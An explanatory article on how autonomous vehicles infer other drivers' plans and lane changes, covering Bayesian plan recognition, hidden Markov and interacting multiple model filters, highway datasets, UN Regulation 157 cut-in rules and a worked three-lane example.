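# How an autonomous vehicle infers other drivers' hidden plans from their motion, and the computational limits of doing so

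## What an observing vehicle sees and what it tries to infer

Plan recognition is the task of inferring an agent's plan from partial observation of its behaviour. Human drivers do it constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, when a car drifts towards a lane marking, the driver alongside eases off before any indicator comes on. An autonomous vehicle has to do this by computation, using the measured positions and speeds of the surrounding cars to estimate what their drivers will do, early enough that it can still brake or hold its lane.

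A simple highway scene illustrates most of the problem. An autonomous vehicle (the observing vehicle) is in the middle of three lanes that all run the same way. A car comes up behind it and then moves into the right lane. The driver of that car (the observed driver) may want to pass on the right, exit, or just drive in the slower lane. All three plans begin with the same lane change. The scene comes from *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring* (Pynadath and Wellman, 2013), first presented at a conference in 1995.

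### What is visible and what is hidden

Sensors measure the lane, position and speed of the car and its neighbours. Pynadath and Wellman divide these measurements into two kinds of evidence. Measurements from before the move describe the context, the road situation in which the driver forms a plan, such as the current lane, a slow vehicle ahead, or a free or occupied lane to the left. Measurements from after the move show the effects of what the driver did. Most earlier work relied on effects, but they argue that context matters just as much. For example, drivers in the highway scene prefer to pass on the left, so a move to the right suggests a plain lane change rather than a pass. It suggests this much less strongly if another car, level with the observing vehicle on its left, blocks the usual route.

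Between context and effects lies everything the sensors cannot reach. It forms a causal chain, from the driver's head down to the road:

- The mental state consists of the driver's beliefs and preferences. In a later model, which Pynadath and Wellman (2013), in *Probabilistic State-Dependent Grammars for Plan Recognition*, describe, it comes down to preferred speed, intended exit and aggressiveness.
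- The higher plan is what the driver means to do over the next few minutes, such as getting past the slow traffic and then leaving the highway.
- The manoeuvre is a short driving action with a purpose: a lane change, a pass, an exit.
- The elementary actions are the individual shifts of lane and speed. Even these are out of sight in the 1995 model, where the observer has only the car's position and speed once each action is over.

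The road affects a driver's plan only through what the driver believes about it. A driver who has not noticed a motorcycle in the blind spot plans as if the next lane were empty. An observing vehicle that reasons from the true positions will then rate a lane change as improbable when it is most dangerous. The 1995 model avoids this problem by assuming that driver and observer both perceive the traffic perfectly, which is convenient but not very realistic.

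The indicator is the one signal that comes straight from the driver, but it is weak evidence because many drivers fail to signal and some signal wrongly. Pynadath and Wellman note that habits are consistent, so someone who pulled out without signalling will probably move back without signalling too. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) uses an older distinction between "intended" recognition, where the agent arranges its behaviour so that others will understand it, and "keyhole" recognition, where the observer just watches. Inferring other drivers' plans is mostly keyhole recognition, with the indicator as a small exception.

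### Explaining a move, predicting the next one

An observing vehicle can try to infer why the car moved right, or predict where it will be in a few seconds. The answers are related but can differ. A driver who has decided to pass may have to wait in the right lane for a gap, so the probability that the car is still in that lane a moment later is slightly higher than the probability that the driver is not passing. An explanation can also draw on later motion. If the car moves back into the middle lane ahead of the observing vehicle, the purpose of the earlier move is fairly clear, but a prediction has to be made before that happens. The observing vehicle can also act to change the other driver's plan, for example by slowing down to open a gap.

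*Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR)*, a conference tutorial (Mirsky, Keren and Geib, 2026), distinguishes several similarly named research problems by their inputs and outputs. Activity recognition takes noisy sensor readings and labels each stretch of them, here as "lane change to the right". Goal recognition takes a sequence of discrete observations and returns a goal, such as "leave at the next exit". Plan recognition returns a structure containing the steps already done, the steps still to come and usually the goal they serve. For the car in the right lane, that might be a passing manoeuvre with the first lane change complete, and the return to the middle lane and then the exit still to come.

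Goal recognition is usually defined by three parts, as in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026): a model of the domain and the actions possible in it, a set of candidate goals, and a sequence of observations. Exactly one candidate is correct, and the recogniser must identify it. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (2025) states explicitly that the candidates are exhaustive and mutually exclusive. This condition fits driving poorly, because a driver can be passing a slow car as one step in heading for an exit, and a flat list of rival goals has no natural way to represent that. This is the main reason to use a plan hierarchy, which breaks plans into subplans and finally into elementary actions.

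Trajectory prediction is a separate task. The survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) defines its input as the recent states of all the road users, together with the map and the traffic rules, and its output as a probability distribution over their states for a fixed number of future time steps. This definition doesn't require the vehicle to infer a manoeuvre or a goal. Drivers with different plans may follow the same path for the next two seconds, and a single plan can produce many paths.

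Mirsky and colleagues advise against using the term "intent recognition" at all, because philosophers, soldiers and civilians mean different things by "intent". Papers on driving use "intention" freely, usually to mean the manoeuvre.

### Ranking the explanations

In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published "Generalized Plan Recognition", which shaped research on the subject for years. They described a library of plans and their steps in formal logic, and defined recognition as finding the smallest set of top-level plans that accounts for every observed action. Kautz gives an example with four plans: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. If someone gets a gun, the method concludes only that they are hunting or robbing a bank, because no other plan includes that step. If they then go to a bank, the method concludes that a robbery is under way, because robbery explains both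 actions with one plan, while the alternative, hunting and cashing a cheque, would require two.

That conclusion would be wrong about a hunter who needs cash. The logical method cannot take into account how common bank robbers are compared with hunters who run errands. Kautz concedes this, and says a major strength of the probabilistic approach is that it can represent some plans as more likely than others from the outset. The logical method also cannot choose between explanations that use the same number of plans. This happens on the highway, where a pass, an exit and a plain lane change each explain the move to the right with a single plan.

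Charniak and Goldman supplied the missing ranking in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) and a 1993 journal article. Their method builds a Bayesian network, a graph of variables linked by probabilities, and finds the most probable plans. In one of their examples, Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. He may be taking a trip or planning to bomb an aeroplane. Each explanation involves one plan, but most readers never think of the bombing because trips are so much more common. If all plans are equally common and independent, the method still prefers fewer plans, because two together are rarer than one alone. If the single plan is rare enough, the method can prefer two common ones, as the hunter example requires.

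This inference uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to understand by counting. Suppose 100 drivers come up behind the observing vehicle (all the numbers here are invented). Sixty plan to stay in the middle lane or pass on the left, 20 want the slower lane, 10 plan to pass on the right and 10 are heading for an exit. These shares are the *prior* probabilities, which the observing vehicle assigns to the plans before it sees a car's next movement. In the next few seconds, 10 of the 20 slower-lane drivers cross to the right, as do 8 of the 10 who plan to pass on the right and 2 of the 10 who are exiting, since the exit is still some way off. None of the other 60 cross. The share of each group that crosses is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing that movement if the driver has that plan. For passing on the right, the likelihood is 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

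Twenty cars have crossed, and 8 of them are passing. So once the observer has seen the car cross, the probability of a pass is 8 in 20, or 40 per cent, up from 10. This is the *posterior*. In symbols:

```
P(plan | evidence) = P(evidence | plan) × P(plan) / P(evidence)
```

The vertical bar means "given", and P(evidence) is the overall chance of the movement, here 20 in 100. Context changes the prior. If a car on the left blocks the usual way past, perhaps 10 of the sixty decide to pass on the right instead. Then 20 drivers have that plan and 16 of them cross, so the posterior is 16 in 28, or about 57 per cent. Passing on the right is now the best explanation for the same movement.

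The rule can identify the driver's plan only if that plan is on the list. Kautz observes that a Bayesian analysis also makes a closed-world assumption, because it treats the hypotheses as disjoint and complete. If the driver swerved to avoid a ladder on the road and no listed plan covers that, the calculation still divides all the probability among passing, exiting and changing lane.

### Keeping a belief up to date

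Both of these early methods treated the observations as a collection and ignored how they unfold over time. *A New Model of Plan Recognition*, a paper dating from 1999 (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 2013), illustrates the problem with an operator on a space station who opens a panel and starts a generator. These actions fit a plan to increase power and equally a plan to make oxygen. As time passes and other actions follow, but nobody starts the oxygen unit, the power plan becomes the better explanation. Neither earlier method could express the fact that an action had not happened yet. This kind of evidence is common on the highway. If the car reaches the right lane and then stays at the observing vehicle's speed, each second without acceleration is evidence against a pass.

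The simplest model that handles evidence over time is the hidden Markov model. It has one hidden variable, such as the driver's manoeuvre, which takes a value at every time step, and two sets of probabilities. The transition model gives the probability of each manoeuvre now, given the manoeuvre one step ago. For example, a driver who is passing is probably still passing half a second later, but may have finished or given up. The observation model gives the probability of each sensor reading under each manoeuvre. The "Markov" assumption is that once the present hidden state is known, the past adds no information about the future. This is false for a driver who has cut across three lanes in the last minute, because those lane changes suggest an aggressiveness that the current manoeuvre doesn't capture. The standard fix is to add aggressiveness to the hidden state.

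Thanks to that assumption the observing vehicle does not have to store everything it has measured. It keeps a belief state, the probability distribution over everything hidden at the present moment, given all observations so far. Write bₜ(x) for the probability that the hidden state at time t is x, and oₜ for the observation at time t. Each new observation then brings a two-part update:

```
predict:     pₜ(x) = Σ P(x | x′) × bₜ₋₁(x′)      (sum over all earlier states x′)
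condition:   bₜ(x) = P(oₜ | x) × pₜ(x) / Nₜ
```

The predict step carries the old belief forward through the transition model, before the filter uses the new reading. This usually makes the belief vaguer, since drivers change their minds. The condition step applies Bayes' rule with pₜ as the prior. It multiplies each state's probability by the likelihood of the new reading, and Nₜ rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the car in the right lane speeds up, a pass becomes more probable. The cycle then repeats with bₜ as the old belief. Researchers still use this scheme. In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) apply a filter of this kind to highD, a dataset of highway traffic, and point out that it amounts to a hidden Markov model.

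A single hidden variable is clumsy when the model has to cover preferred speed, intended exit and manoeuvre together. A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) splits the hidden state into separate variables and repeats the same set at each time step, with links only where one variable directly influences another. A hidden Markov model is a DBN with one hidden variable per step. In the driving case, the intended exit mostly carries over from one step to the next. The manoeuvre depends on the exit, the preferred speed and the car in front, and the movement depends on the manoeuvre. The update is the same in principle, but x now stands for a combination of values, and the belief state may need an entry for every combination.

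### Driving as a test case

Groups at Berkeley and Michigan began applying this research to driving in the mid-1990s. In *Automatic Symbolic Traffic Scene Analysis Using Belief Networks*, Huang, Koller and colleagues (1994) extracted vehicle paths from camera images and passed them to a DBN that inferred lane changes and stalled cars. In *The BATmobile*, Forbes, Huang and colleagues (1995) used the same kind of network in a simulated automated taxi to handle faulty sensors and uncertainty about what other vehicles would do. The Michigan group contributed the three-lane scene and the model of the driver's planning.

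*Decision-Theoretic Reasoning for Traffic Monitoring and Vehicle Control* (Wellman and Russell, 1995), the final report of a joint project, gives two reasons why traffic was attractive as a research problem. Drivers choose from a small set of manoeuvres, so a model can list them. Their intentions may not be measurable at all, so a controller that acts only on the latest sensor reading will make mistakes. The project's software kept a separate dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) for each tracked vehicle, with variables for its position, its speed and what its driver intended to do.

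Wellman and Russell compare the dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) with the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method that represents a car's position as a single bell curve. If debris lies directly ahead of a car, its driver will go around it to the left or right. A DBN can put probability on both sides and almost none in the middle, whereas a bell curve centred between the two puts most of it on the debris. They thought methods such as DBNs would eventually help cars avoid collisions, but expected fixed roadside cameras to use them first, because they did not expect the sensors a car would need to be widely available soon.

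## Recognising a single manoeuvre from position and speed

An observing vehicle must detect that another car is leaving its lane before it can tell whether that car is overtaking or exiting. For this first step, it only has to decide whether the car is keeping its lane or changing it. Most of the evidence comes from five signals: the car's closing speed on the vehicle ahead, the gap in the next lane, the car's lateral offset, its lateral speed and its indicator.

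### What each signal reveals, and when

Closing speed is usually the first sign of a lane change. A driver gaining 5 metres per second on a lorry 50 metres ahead has ten seconds to brake or change lane, and a large gap in the next lane makes a change more likely. Neither signal shows when the driver will change lane, and many drivers slow down instead. Kılınç and colleagues tested how much this evidence adds by giving one version of their filter only the car's own speeds and accelerations, and giving others the distances and relative speeds of neighbouring vehicles too. When boosted decision trees supplied the likelihoods, the data on neighbouring vehicles generally helped, most of all at long prediction horizons. A rule that used only lateral speed did worse than every other method once the horizon reached three seconds.

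Lateral offset (distance from the centre of the lane) and lateral speed are more direct evidence, but drivers also drift within their lane. Jokhio, Olleja and colleagues (2024) measured this drift in *Exploring turn signal usage patterns in lane changes*, using highways around Gothenburg, when no other car was influencing the driver. For 90 per cent of the time, the car stayed within 0.42 metres of the centre on the right and 0.36 metres on the left, and its lateral speed did not exceed 0.17 metres per second (m/s).

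They then had to decide what sideways speed marks the start of a lane change. When they set the threshold at 0.20 m/s or higher, video showed that some cars had already crossed the line before reaching it. They chose 0.15 m/s, and also counted cases where a slow-moving car came within 5 centimetres of the marking. But drivers who are staying in their lane can also drift at 0.15 m/s. This did little harm in their study, because they had already picked out the stretches of driving that contained a lane change. An observing vehicle doesn't know in advance which stretches contain one, so with the same threshold it would flag an ordinary lane-keeping driver at least a tenth of the time.

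A highway lane change typically takes about four to six seconds, so the car reaches the lane line about two or three seconds after it starts to move sideways. These figures depend heavily on when the analyst marks the start of the manoeuvre.

The indicator can give earlier notice, if the driver uses it. In the 1,791 lane changes that Jokhio and colleagues analysed, drivers signalled before the start in 59.9 per cent, only after it in 32.9 per cent, and never in 7.2 per cent. The drivers were not quite typical, because Volvo recruited most of them from its own staff and 11 professionals made nearly 40 per cent of the lane changes. Earlier American studies found overall signalling rates from 44 to 92 per cent, with the highest in a study that put an observer in the passenger seat. In crashes and near-crashes that NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, examined, 85 per cent of drivers signalled during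 planned moves to the left, but only 24 per cent did during unplanned ones.

A lit indicator is much stronger evidence for a lane change than an unlit one is against it. If 60% of drivers signal before they change lane, and nobody else signals, an unlit indicator only reduces the odds of a lane change to 40% of what they were. Indicators are also least reliable in sudden moves, where a warning would be most useful.

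### A two-hypothesis filter worked by hand

The predict-and-condition update from the previous section can combine readings over time. Suppose the observing vehicle measures one thing, the other car's lateral speed towards the next lane, every half second. The model needs these numbers:

```
starting belief:    change 0.05, keep 0.95
switching:          keep → change 0.005 per step
                    change → keep 0.10 per step
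lateral speed:      if keeping,  mean 0,    standard deviation 0.10 m/s
                    if changing, mean 0.40, standard deviation 0.20 m/s
```

The 0.10 m/s fits the Gothenburg measurements, since a bell curve that wide has 90 per cent of its area within 0.17 m/s of zero. The other values are invented but consistent with one another. A lane change lasts ten steps (five seconds) on average, a driver starts one about every 100 seconds, and so drivers spend about 5 per cent of their time changing lane. The likelihood of a reading v is the height of the bell curve (the Gaussian) with mean m and standard deviation s:

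```
f(v) = exp(−(v − m)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))
```

These heights can exceed one, which does no harm because only their ratio affects the result. The first reading is 0.10 m/s, and the update runs as follows:

```
predict:     change = 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.050     keep = 0.950
likelihood:  change = 0.65                                   keep = 2.42
multiply:    change = 0.032                                  keep = 2.30
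rescale:     change = 0.032 / (0.032 + 2.30) = 0.014
```

The next two readings are 0.20 and 0.30 m/s. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a road where lane changes are a tenth as common, with a starting belief of 0.005 and a keep-to-change probability of 0.0005.

| Reading | Likelihood if keeping | Likelihood if changing | Probability of a change | Same, with changes ten times rarer |
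|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s | 2.42 | 0.65 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 m/s | 0.54 | 1.21 | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.30 m/s | 0.044 | 1.76 | 62% | 14% |

The first reading lowers the probability of a lane change, because 0.10 m/s is ordinary wander within a lane. The third is 40 times more likely if the car is changing lanes than if it is keeping its lane, and it raises the probability of a lane change above one half. On the road where lane changes are rare, the same three readings still make lane keeping more likely. A fourth reading of 0.30 m/s would raise the probability of a lane change there to 85 per cent, so in this example the lower base rate delays the warning by about half a second.

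Much of this effect comes from the switching probability. If the starting belief is ten times lower but the switching probability stays at 0.005, the third posterior is 44 per cent. The starting belief gradually loses its influence, but the filter applies the switching probability at every step. If an engineer sets the switching probability too high, perhaps by estimating it from data with too many lane changes, the filter will produce false alarms for as long as it runs.

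The same bell curves show that earlier warnings bring more false alarms. Suppose the vehicle dropped the filter and raised an alarm whenever lateral speed passed a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.20 m/s, about one reading in 44 from a lane-keeping car would trigger it, or some 160 false alarms per neighbouring car per hour. A limit of 0.30 m/s would cut that to about ten, but in the sequence above it would delay the alarm by half a second, during which the gap to a vehicle closing at 10 m/s would shrink by 5 metres.

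### One motion model per manoeuvre

The filter in the worked example treats the sideways speed as a random draw from one of two bell curves and does not model how a car moves. The interacting multiple model (IMM) filter does, by running a separate Kalman filter for each manoeuvre, typically lane keeping, a lane change to the left and a lane change to the right. Each Kalman filter predicts the car's next position and speed assuming its manoeuvre is under way, then corrects the prediction with the measurement. The manoeuvre whose predictions are closest to the measurements gains probability.

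Write μᵢ for the current probability of manoeuvre i, πᵢⱼ for the probability of switching from i to j, and xᵢ and Pᵢ for filter i's estimate of the car's state and the uncertainty in it. The new measurement is z. One step of the IMM filter is:

```
mix:        cⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢⱼ μᵢ                 wᵢⱼ = πᵢⱼ μᵢ / cⱼ
            x̄ⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ                 P̄ⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ [Pᵢ + (xᵢ − x̄ⱼ)(xᵢ − x̄ⱼ)ᵀ]
filter:     run Kalman filter j from x̄ⱼ, P̄ⱼ with measurement z
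            → new xⱼ, Pⱼ, prediction error eⱼ and its expected spread Sⱼ
reweight:   μⱼ = cⱼ × N(eⱼ; 0, Sⱼ) / (sum of the same product over all j)
```

Computing cⱼ is the predict step of the simpler filter, and the reweighting is its condition step. The likelihood N(eⱼ; 0, Sⱼ) is the height of a bell curve at the prediction error eⱼ, so a manoeuvre loses probability when its filter's error is larger than expected.

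Mixing stops the computation per step from growing over time. The driver may have switched manoeuvre at any past step, so an exact answer would need a separate Kalman filter for every possible history. With three manoeuvres, that makes 59,049 filters after ten steps. The mixing step instead starts each filter from a weighted blend of the previous three estimates, with wider uncertainty where they disagreed. The blend is an approximation because it replaces several bell curves with one. With M manoeuvres and n numbers in the state, the computation per step grows roughly as M × n³ for the Kalman updates plus M² × n² for the mixing. For three manoeuvres and six numbers (position, speed and acceleration, along the road and across it), this is a few thousand arithmetic operations per car.

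With fixed settings, the IMM filter can perform badly. *DNC-IMM* (Byun and Kong, 2026) tested one on highD using macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three manoeuvres. Each F1 score combines precision (the share of predictions of that manoeuvre that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases detected). A filter that always predicted lane keeping would score at most 0.33. The plain IMM filter scored 0.53 one second before the car crossed the line, 0.54 at two seconds and 0.45 at three, largely because it was biased towards lane keeping. Adding a small neural network that adjusts the switching probabilities and likelihoods at every step raised the scores to 0.97, 0.96 and 0.88. The network uses context, such as gaps and the speeds of nearby cars, but also the last second of the car's own motion, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from context.

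### How early a lane change shows in recorded traffic

Most recent tests use highD, a dataset that researchers recorded from drones over German highways in 2017 and 2018. It covers 147 hours and more than 110,000 vehicle paths, according to *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025). A related dataset, exiD, covers ramps, where cars merge and leave. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) and *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) each report results on both datasets.

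| Study | Data | Meaning of the warning time | Measure | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and Kong | highD | time left before the car crosses the line | macro F1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Kılınç and colleagues | highD | a lane change occurs within this time | accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* | highD | prediction horizon | macro F1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
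| same | exiD | prediction horizon | macro F1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* | highD | prediction horizon | macro F1 | 0.94 | – | 0.88 |
| same | exiD | prediction horizon | macro F1 | 0.90 | – | 0.78 |

The rows are less comparable than they look because the studies define "three seconds" differently. Byun and Kong count back from the moment the car crosses the lane line. Kılınç and colleagues label a moment "left" if the car changes lanes to the left at any point within the horizon, so a three-second prediction can come when the car is half a second from the line. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) uses NGSIM, recordings of two American freeways (I-80 and US-101), and counts back from the annotated start of the manoeuvre. If a driver then takes two seconds to reach the line, a three-second warning comes five seconds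 before the crossing. All the methods in that study improved as the start came closer.

Scores fall faster at ramps. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion* attributes this to drivers who show faint signs of a lane change and then revise the plan because a gap closes or another car presses them. If so, a better filter would recover only part of the loss, because some of these drivers have not yet decided what to do.

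Accuracy is a poor measure of a lane-change predictor when lane changes are rare. In the highD samples that *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* used, lane keeping outnumbered changes to each side by about 29 to 1, even after steps to reduce the imbalance. A program that always predicted "keep" would be right 94 per cent of the time on those samples.

Balanced test sets create the opposite problem, because they understate the share of alarms that would be false when lane changes are rare. On one such set, with a four-second horizon, the best filter that Kılınç and colleagues built missed 5.6 per cent of changes to the left and 9.2 per cent of changes to the right. It raised a false alarm in 1.7 per cent of lane-keeping cases, and nearly 99 per cent of its alarms were correct. If the error rates stayed the same but there were 29 lane-keeping cases for every one change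 to the left and one to the right, the additional lane-keeping cases would produce more false alarms, and only about 79 per cent of alarms would be correct. With 290 lane-keeping cases, the figure would be about 27 per cent.

Another test measured whether each method could sustain its warning. Under a lenient rule, a lane change counts as caught if its estimated probability passes the alarm level once, early enough. The filter then did about as well as the same classifier applied to each frame separately. Under a strict rule, the probability must stay above the alarm level until the car crosses. The filter caught more lane changes under this rule when the required warning time was no more than about three seconds. Sustained warnings matter for control because a vehicle that reacts to every brief rise in probability will brake and release repeatedly.

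Memory also helps when sensors fail. In a simulated blackout that removed even the car's own speed readings for stretches, a version of the filter with a memory of 3.2 seconds was right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent with no memory. The two main versions of the filter take little computing, needing less than 0.02 milliseconds per frame on a laptop.

### When a cut-in legally counts as perceptible

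A regulator has to fix a point at which a cut-in becomes perceptible, in order to say which collisions an automated vehicle should have avoided. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping systems, which can drive at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians. The system must avoid hitting a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed if two further conditions hold. The car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre passes a line 0.3 metres beyond the lane marking. And at that moment the time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, must satisfy

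```
TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s
```

where v_rel is the closing speed. The first term is what it takes to remove the closing speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the second leaves 0.35 seconds before that braking takes hold. For a closing speed of 10 m/s the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. If the gap is shorter than that, this clause does not oblige the system to avoid the crash.

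An annex describes two model drivers, as guidance on which cut-ins a "competent and careful" human could have prevented. The simpler model assumes that a car normally wanders up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. Beyond that, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and treats the situation as dangerous only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The wander allowance agrees well with the Gothenburg data, where drivers stayed within 0.36 to 0.42 metres 90 per cent of the time. However, ordinary drivers still exceed the allowance fairly often without intending to change lanes, so the two-second condition prevents many false alarms.

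This model driver begins braking after the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres off-centre. A car moving sideways at 0.5 m/s is 0.95 metres off-centre by then, just past the 0.85 metres at which a 1.8-metre-wide car in a 3.5-metre lane reaches the line. Real drivers seem to react at about the same point. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) examined 249 normal and 77 dangerous cut-ins and found that most drivers began braking when the other car reached the lane line.

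The second model driver judges a cut-in without a fixed offset, by comparing how long the other car needs to close the sideways gap with how long the automated vehicle needs to drive past it. If the other car would close the gap first, allowing a margin of 0.1 seconds, and the distance ahead is also too short, the model driver brakes in proportion to the danger. It extrapolates the current motion in a straight line and does not estimate what the other driver intends.

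When the automated vehicle itself plans to change lane, the United Nations text further requires it to assess whether another car might move into the same space, based on signs such as that car's indicator, its motion and the surrounding traffic. In July 2026 the United Nations (2026) circulated a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, which counts as adopted unless countries block it within six months.

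### Drifts, abandoned changes and identical beginnings

The hand-worked filter handles slow drift poorly. Suppose a distracted driver drifts sideways at a steady 0.20 m/s. Each reading is only 2.2 times more likely if the driver is changing lanes than if not, but after five readings the probability of a lane change has risen from 5 to 64 per cent. In those two seconds the car has moved 0.4 metres sideways, about as far as the Gothenburg drivers normally strayed. The filter treats each reading as independent evidence, although all five come from the same drift. Kılınç and colleagues also assume independence and say that it probably holds only approximately.

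In *Plan Recognition by Program Execution in Continuous Temporal Domains*, Schwering, Beck and colleagues instead allow for wander by surrounding the straight path with corridors of several widths, each with a probability that reflects how many drivers weave that much. A car inside its corridor still counts as driving straight, however many readings show it off-centre. Widening the corridors would delay the recognition of real lane changes, so there is still a trade-off between warning time and false alarms.

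Abandoned lane changes complicate the labels as well as the filter. A driver may start to move left, notice a motorcycle and return. If the label depends on crossing the line, this counts as lane keeping, and a lane-change alarm counts as an error even though the driver intended to change lane at the time. A filter trained on such labels learns to predict crossings, which are often what matters for safety, but its output is not quite the probability that the driver wants to change lane. The difference matters if the driver tries again ten seconds later, because a filter that has returned to "keep" has lost the evidence of the first attempt.

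Some plans also begin with the same movements. Schwering and colleagues write each plan as a short program, and their program for overtaking begins by calling the one for an ordinary change to the left. The two programs predict the same positions until the driver accelerates past the slower car and pulls back in. In the three-lane scene, passing and exiting both begin with a change to the right, so an IMM filter can assign that change a probability of 99 per cent without distinguishing the two plans. If both kinds of driver cross the line in the same way, the two likelihoods are equal and cancel in Bayes' rule. The odds of a pass against an exit then stay the same as before the car moved, and depend entirely on the vehicle's prior information about the driver and the road.

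## Modelling how a driver chooses and carries out a plan

When a pass and an exit begin with the same lane change, an observing vehicle can tell them apart only by working out which plan the driver had reason to choose, which requires a model of how drivers choose. Pynadath and Wellman built two such models for highway driving. The first, from 1995, is a Bayesian network that covers a single manoeuvre. The second, from 2000, is a probabilistic state-dependent grammar (PSDG), which generates one manoeuvre after another for as long as the car stays on the highway. Both assume that drivers choose plans that suit their preferences, given what they believe about the road, so evidence about those preferences and beliefs is also evidence about the plan, even before the car moves.

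### From the road to the plan and back

The 1995 network has five groups of variables, and each group influences the next.

| Group | Variables | Can the observer see them? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | lane, distance along the highway, speed, and whether a car occupies each of eight neighbouring spaces | yes |
| Mental state | intended exit, preferred speed | no |
| Plan | lane manoeuvre, direction of any pass, acceleration | no |
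| Actions | two successive steps, each with a lane shift and a speed change | no |
| Effects | lane, position and speed after each step | yes |

The eight spaces are ahead, behind, left, right and the four diagonals. The 2026 filter of Kılınç and colleagues uses the same eight spaces, but with measured distances and speeds instead of yes-or-no values. It outputs only "keep", "left" or "right", and has no variable for where the driver wants to go or how fast.

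In the 1995 network, the two preferences affect the plan through simple comparisons. One variable records whether the intended exit is the next one, and another records whether the current speed is too slow, too fast or about right for this driver. If the observing vehicle has followed the car for a while, it can use what it has learned about the driver's preferred speed to set the prior probabilities.

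The driver then chooses a plan. The choice of acceleration depends only on whether the current speed suits the driver, so its probability table needs just three rows. The lane manoeuvre depends on the current lane, the speed and the cars nearby. For example, a driver who is going slower than they want behind another car will probably pass on the left if that lane is free. A single table for the whole decision would need 4 × 3 × 2 × 2⁸ = 6,144 rows, to cover four lane positions (one of them off the highway), three judgements about speed, two about the exit and eight yes-or-no variables for neighbouring cars. Linking each part of the plan only to the factors that influence it keeps the network's tables smaller.

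Every plan produces two steps. A one-lane shift to the right is a move right and then a step in the same lane, whereas a pass on the right is a move right and then a move left. The starting lane and the shift in each step fully determine the lane the car ends up in, but not its speed, because drivers accelerate by different amounts. The network uses observations only from the end of each step, so on a real road it would need something like the previous section's lane-change filters to detect that a step had happened.

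### One movement, three readings

In the three-lane scene, the observing vehicle enters three facts into the network: the other car was in the middle lane, it had a vehicle directly ahead (the observing vehicle itself), and it is now in the right lane. Pynadath and Wellman then add two more pieces of context, one at a time, and read off the probabilities after each.

| Evidence, besides the move to the right | One-lane shift | Pass |
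|---|---|---|
| The observing vehicle was directly ahead | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Also, another car blocked the way past on the left | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Also, all the other neighbouring spaces were empty | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The movement is identical in all three rows, and a one-lane shift and a pass on the right both begin with it. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and the odds depend only on how often drivers choose each plan in that context:

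```
odds of a pass     P(pass | context) × P(on the right | pass, context)
against a shift =  ───────────────────────────────────────────────────
                          P(one-lane shift right | context)
```

In the first row the odds are 0.35 to 0.64, or 0.55, because most drivers who want to pass go left. When a car blocks the left, more of them pass on the right, and the odds roughly double to 1.15.

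In the last row, the blocking car remains and every other space is clear, which raises the odds to 1.56. Pynadath and Wellman do not explain this increase. One likely reason is that the earlier odds included the chance of a car in the right lane, which would have made a pass there unattractive. They may also have included the chance that the driver was moving over to let a car behind go by.

In the first row, the probability of exiting is below 0.01. The project report by Wellman and Russell attributes this to the network's lack of information about where the exits are. A vehicle with a map could supply their locations, and the probability would presumably be much higher just before an exit.

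The network can also predict the car's next lane. In the first row, the car has a 0.65 probability of staying in the right lane and a 0.34 probability of returning to the middle. Once another car blocks the left lane, these two outcomes become almost equally likely, at 0.51 and 0.48.

These figures show which way context should move a belief, but they are weak evidence of how far, because the modellers set the probabilities in the tables by judgement rather than from counts of real drivers. Slightly different tables could easily reverse a result as close as 0.53 to 0.46.

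### Indicators that are missing or wrong

The network has one indicator variable for each of the two steps. Both variables depend on the lane manoeuvre and the direction of any pass, and their probability tables give some weight to drivers who don't signal or signal the wrong way. A wrong signal therefore lowers the probability of the true plan but can't rule it out.

If the observing vehicle can't see another car's indicator, perhaps because a lorry is in the way, the indicator variable stays unset and the other probabilities don't change. For example, the October 1995 project report describes a version of the network with no indicator variables, and Wellman and Russell give exactly the same posteriors for the three-lane scene. But seeing that the indicator is off is evidence, and its strength depends on the driver's habits.

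A link between the two indicator variables represents those habits. In the second row of the table, for example, a pass and a shift are about equally likely. Suppose the car is now in the right lane with its left indicator off. The following numbers are invented. Drivers who are passing signal their second move 90 per cent of the time if they signalled the first, and 20 per cent of the time if they didn't. Drivers who are staying in the right lane signal left by mistake 2 per cent of the time.

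| First move | Left indicator now | Probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| signalled | off | 11% |
| signalled | on | 98% |
| not signalled | off | 48% |
| not signalled | on | 92% |

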